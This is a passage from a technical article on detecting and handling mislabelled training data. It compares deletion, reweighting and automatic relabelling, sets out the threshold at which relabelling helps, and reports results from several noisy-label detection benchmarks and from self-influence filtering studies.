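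Equal shares also waste reading time when annotators made most of their mistakes in a few classes. After the first batch, the reviewer can assign more reading to the classes with the highest yield. The label-swap audit may also help. On CIFAR-100N, the share of each class that it flagged after two epochs correlated with the true error rate at 0.93 for one network and 0.84 for the other. These methods all use the recorded class, so they don't help within a single class. Covert offences filed as harmless all have the same recorded class, so a reviewer worried about coverage there would have to group messages by something else, such as their source.

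### What to do with the suspects

Reading an example before changing it is the safest choice, and everything else is a way to save that time.

| Action | If the label was wrong | If the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Read and correct | The label becomes right | Nothing changes |
| Delete | The error disappears, with its text or picture | The model loses a good example |
| Lower its weight | The error does less harm | The example teaches less |
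| Keep the input, drop the label | The model can still learn from the input | The model loses a good label |
| Relabel automatically | The label becomes right if the proposal is | The dataset gains an error |

Deletion usually does little harm when a class has plenty of correct examples, even if an occasional good one is lost along with the errors. Li and colleagues removed as many random examples as their audit had flagged, in some cases more than half the training set, and test accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. Deletion is also the natural choice for an item that fits none of the categories.

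Automatic relabelling needs a more precise list. If a share $P$ of the suspects is wrong and the proposed label is right for a share $q$ of those, relabelling fixes $Pq$ errors per suspect and creates $1-P$ new ones. It reduces the number of errors only if

$$P>\frac{1}{1+q}$$

With two classes, if the recorded label is wrong, the other must be right, so $q$ is 1 and more than half of the suspects must be mislabelled for relabelling to help. Han and Tsvetkov's flipped messages fell just short of that. In the label-swap audit, a median of 73% of the proposed labels were correct, which raises the threshold to 58%. Deletion has no such threshold, so it is the better automatic option when many of the suspects may be correctly labelled.

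Giving suspicious examples lower weights avoids a hard cut-off between them and trusted examples. This suits scores that are informative on average but unreliable for any one example, as self-influence is on most text datasets. The weights still have to be chosen, and Ren and colleagues needed a small clean set to compute theirs.

### A benchmark with rule-made errors

George and colleagues tested both deletion and correction on 19 datasets, ten of text and nine of tabular data, including film reviews, spam messages and census records. Each dataset came with true labels and with labels produced by automatic rules, such as a keyword that marks a review as positive. Each had between four and about 20,000 rules. When several rules applied to an example, it got the majority label, and the researchers left out examples that no rule covered. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 50% of the resulting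 labels were wrong.

For comparison, a second version of each dataset contained random errors. Each example in it had a 30% chance of receiving a label drawn at random from all the classes.

They compared ten detectors, including TracIn, self-influence from influence functions, the loss, area under the margin, confident learning and AGRA, the method that compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of a minibatch. The underlying models were linear models and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Each detector then faced two tests:

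- In the relabelling test, the 10% of examples that the detector trusted least received their true labels.
- In the filtering test, the pipeline deleted a share of the least trusted examples, anywhere from none to 90%, and used a validation set to choose the share.

The benchmark measured the test loss of a model trained on the resulting data, scaled so that training on all the data, errors included, scored 200 and training on only the correctly labelled examples scored 100. Including tuning, the benchmark required training about three million models.

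AGRA was the most consistent detector, but there was no clear winner, and the results of different detectors overlapped heavily. The plots include TracIn and self-influence, but the text gives no rank or figures for them. Among the methods borrowed from deep learning, the discussion lists area under the margin and a method based on the variance of input gradients as promising. It doesn't mention TracIn, and it reports that some methods in this group brought no significant improvement. The benchmark used no neural networks for these 19 datasets, so TracIn's results here are weak evidence of how well it would work with a neural network. AGRA's good result suggests that gradient direction is informative about errors produced by rules.

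Filtering usually worked less well on rule-made errors than on random ones, and a detector's result on one kind didn't predict its result on the other. Part of the gap may come from the number of errors. In a dataset with two classes, half of the randomly drawn labels match the original, so only about 15% end up wrong. The rules produced a higher error rate in ten of the 15 two-class datasets. The lack of correlation is harder to explain this way, and is another reason not to choose a detector based on tests with random errors.

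On most datasets, relabelling the least trusted tenth of the training examples gave a better model than relabelling a random tenth. Filtering out the least trusted examples usually beat training on everything, but only when the validation set had clean labels. When the rules that labelled the training data had also labelled the validation set, filtering didn't help, and tuning most often led to deleting nothing. The validation labels contained the rules' mistakes too, so a model that had learned those mistakes looked accurate.

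The two tests don't settle whether correction is better than deletion for a given amount of work, because relabelling used true labels for a tenth of the data while filtering used a clean validation set. George and colleagues question the value of filtering because anybody with clean examples could train on them. Reviewers benefit from checking the labels of the test examples first, since errors in those labels may make a real improvement look like a loss of accuracy.

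Detection accuracy was also only mildly correlated with the quality of the final model. Two detectors can find the same number of errors but delete different correct examples, and some correct examples are much harder to replace than others.

### Newer benchmarks

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also found that no single method was best across 17 combinations of dataset and error type. For each method, the study checked as many of the top-ranked examples as there were errors in the data, and measured the share of errors missed. The most consistent method averages the model's predicted probabilities over all epochs, then takes the difference between the recorded label's probability and the highest probability among the other labels. The table compares this method with the loss at the last epoch, where training stopped at the best validation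 result.

| Data | Labels wrong | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, errors name the next class | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, cleanest set | 9.0% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest set | 40.2% | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, labels from the web | 38.3% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, labels from the web | 18.5% | 43.8% | 35.1% |

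The margin missed 7% of random errors and 13–35% of real ones, which supports George and colleagues' view that random errors are too easy a test. The benchmark's other result supports using several checkpoints, with or without gradients. Pickler and colleagues left out gradient and influence scores, so their results don't show where TracIn would have ranked. They also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that the number of errors is known in advance, neither of which is true in a real review.

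Some of the original group have since worked on the model that supplies the predictions. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) found that calibrating this model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, improves detection.

### Filtering by self-influence, and an adaptive alternative

Bejan and colleagues tested deleting the examples with the highest self-influence without reading them first. For the results below, they used influence functions and kept the best of three choices of layers, which makes filtering look somewhat better than it would in practice. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

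| Training data | Test data | Deleted | Result without deletion | Result with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl translations | News | 90% | 21.4 BLEU | 30.5 BLEU |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 20.6 F1 | 23.5 F1 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | 64.0 F1 | 63.1 F1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 2% | 80.2 F1 | 79.7 F1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | 80.2 F1 | 77.0 F1 |
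| Wikipedia toxic comments | Same source | 5% | 92.6% accuracy | 93.2% accuracy |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | Civil Comments | 10% | 95.3% accuracy | 95.4% accuracy |

Deleting examples helped a great deal on Paracrawl, where most of the data was noise. It hurt on the two question-answering datasets when the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, and it hurt most on TriviaQA, which people had carefully written and checked. It made little difference on toxic comments. Bejan and colleagues suggest that filtering helps more when the test data come from a different source, because a model that has learned a source's systematic errors scores better on a test set from that source. The results on both question-answering datasets fit this explanation, but the toxicity results go the other way, with differences too small to mean much.

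Choosing how much to delete is a large part of the problem, since the best share ranged from nothing to 90%. One alternative keeps every example, sorts the examples by self-influence into 5 to 25 equal groups, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose the group for each training step. The algorithm learns by trial and error which groups give the highest reward, which is either the drop in loss or the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training batch and a batch of development examples. It chooses a group less often once that group stops helping, but still tries it occasionally.

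| Data and measure | All data | TracIn, filtered | TracIn, adaptive | Influence functions, filtered | Influence functions, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl, BLEU | 21.4 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Toxic comments, F1 | 67.4 | – | – | 67.2 | 70.6 |

The adaptive schedule beat filtering in every comparison, but on Natural Questions it gained only about 0.3 points over ordinary training. The gain on toxic comments depended on the number of groups, with a score of 70.6 for ten groups and 67.6 for 25. On Paracrawl, a well-chosen filter was ahead early in training, before the algorithm had learned which groups to avoid. Grouping by text length, rare words or question type brought almost no gain on the question-answering data, so self-influence contributed something that these simpler measures of difficulty didn't.

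On Paracrawl, the algorithm soon trained almost entirely on the 8% of sentence pairs with the lowest self-influence, close to what the best filter had kept. On toxic comments, it drew heavily throughout training on the group with the highest self-influence, which a filter would have deleted first.
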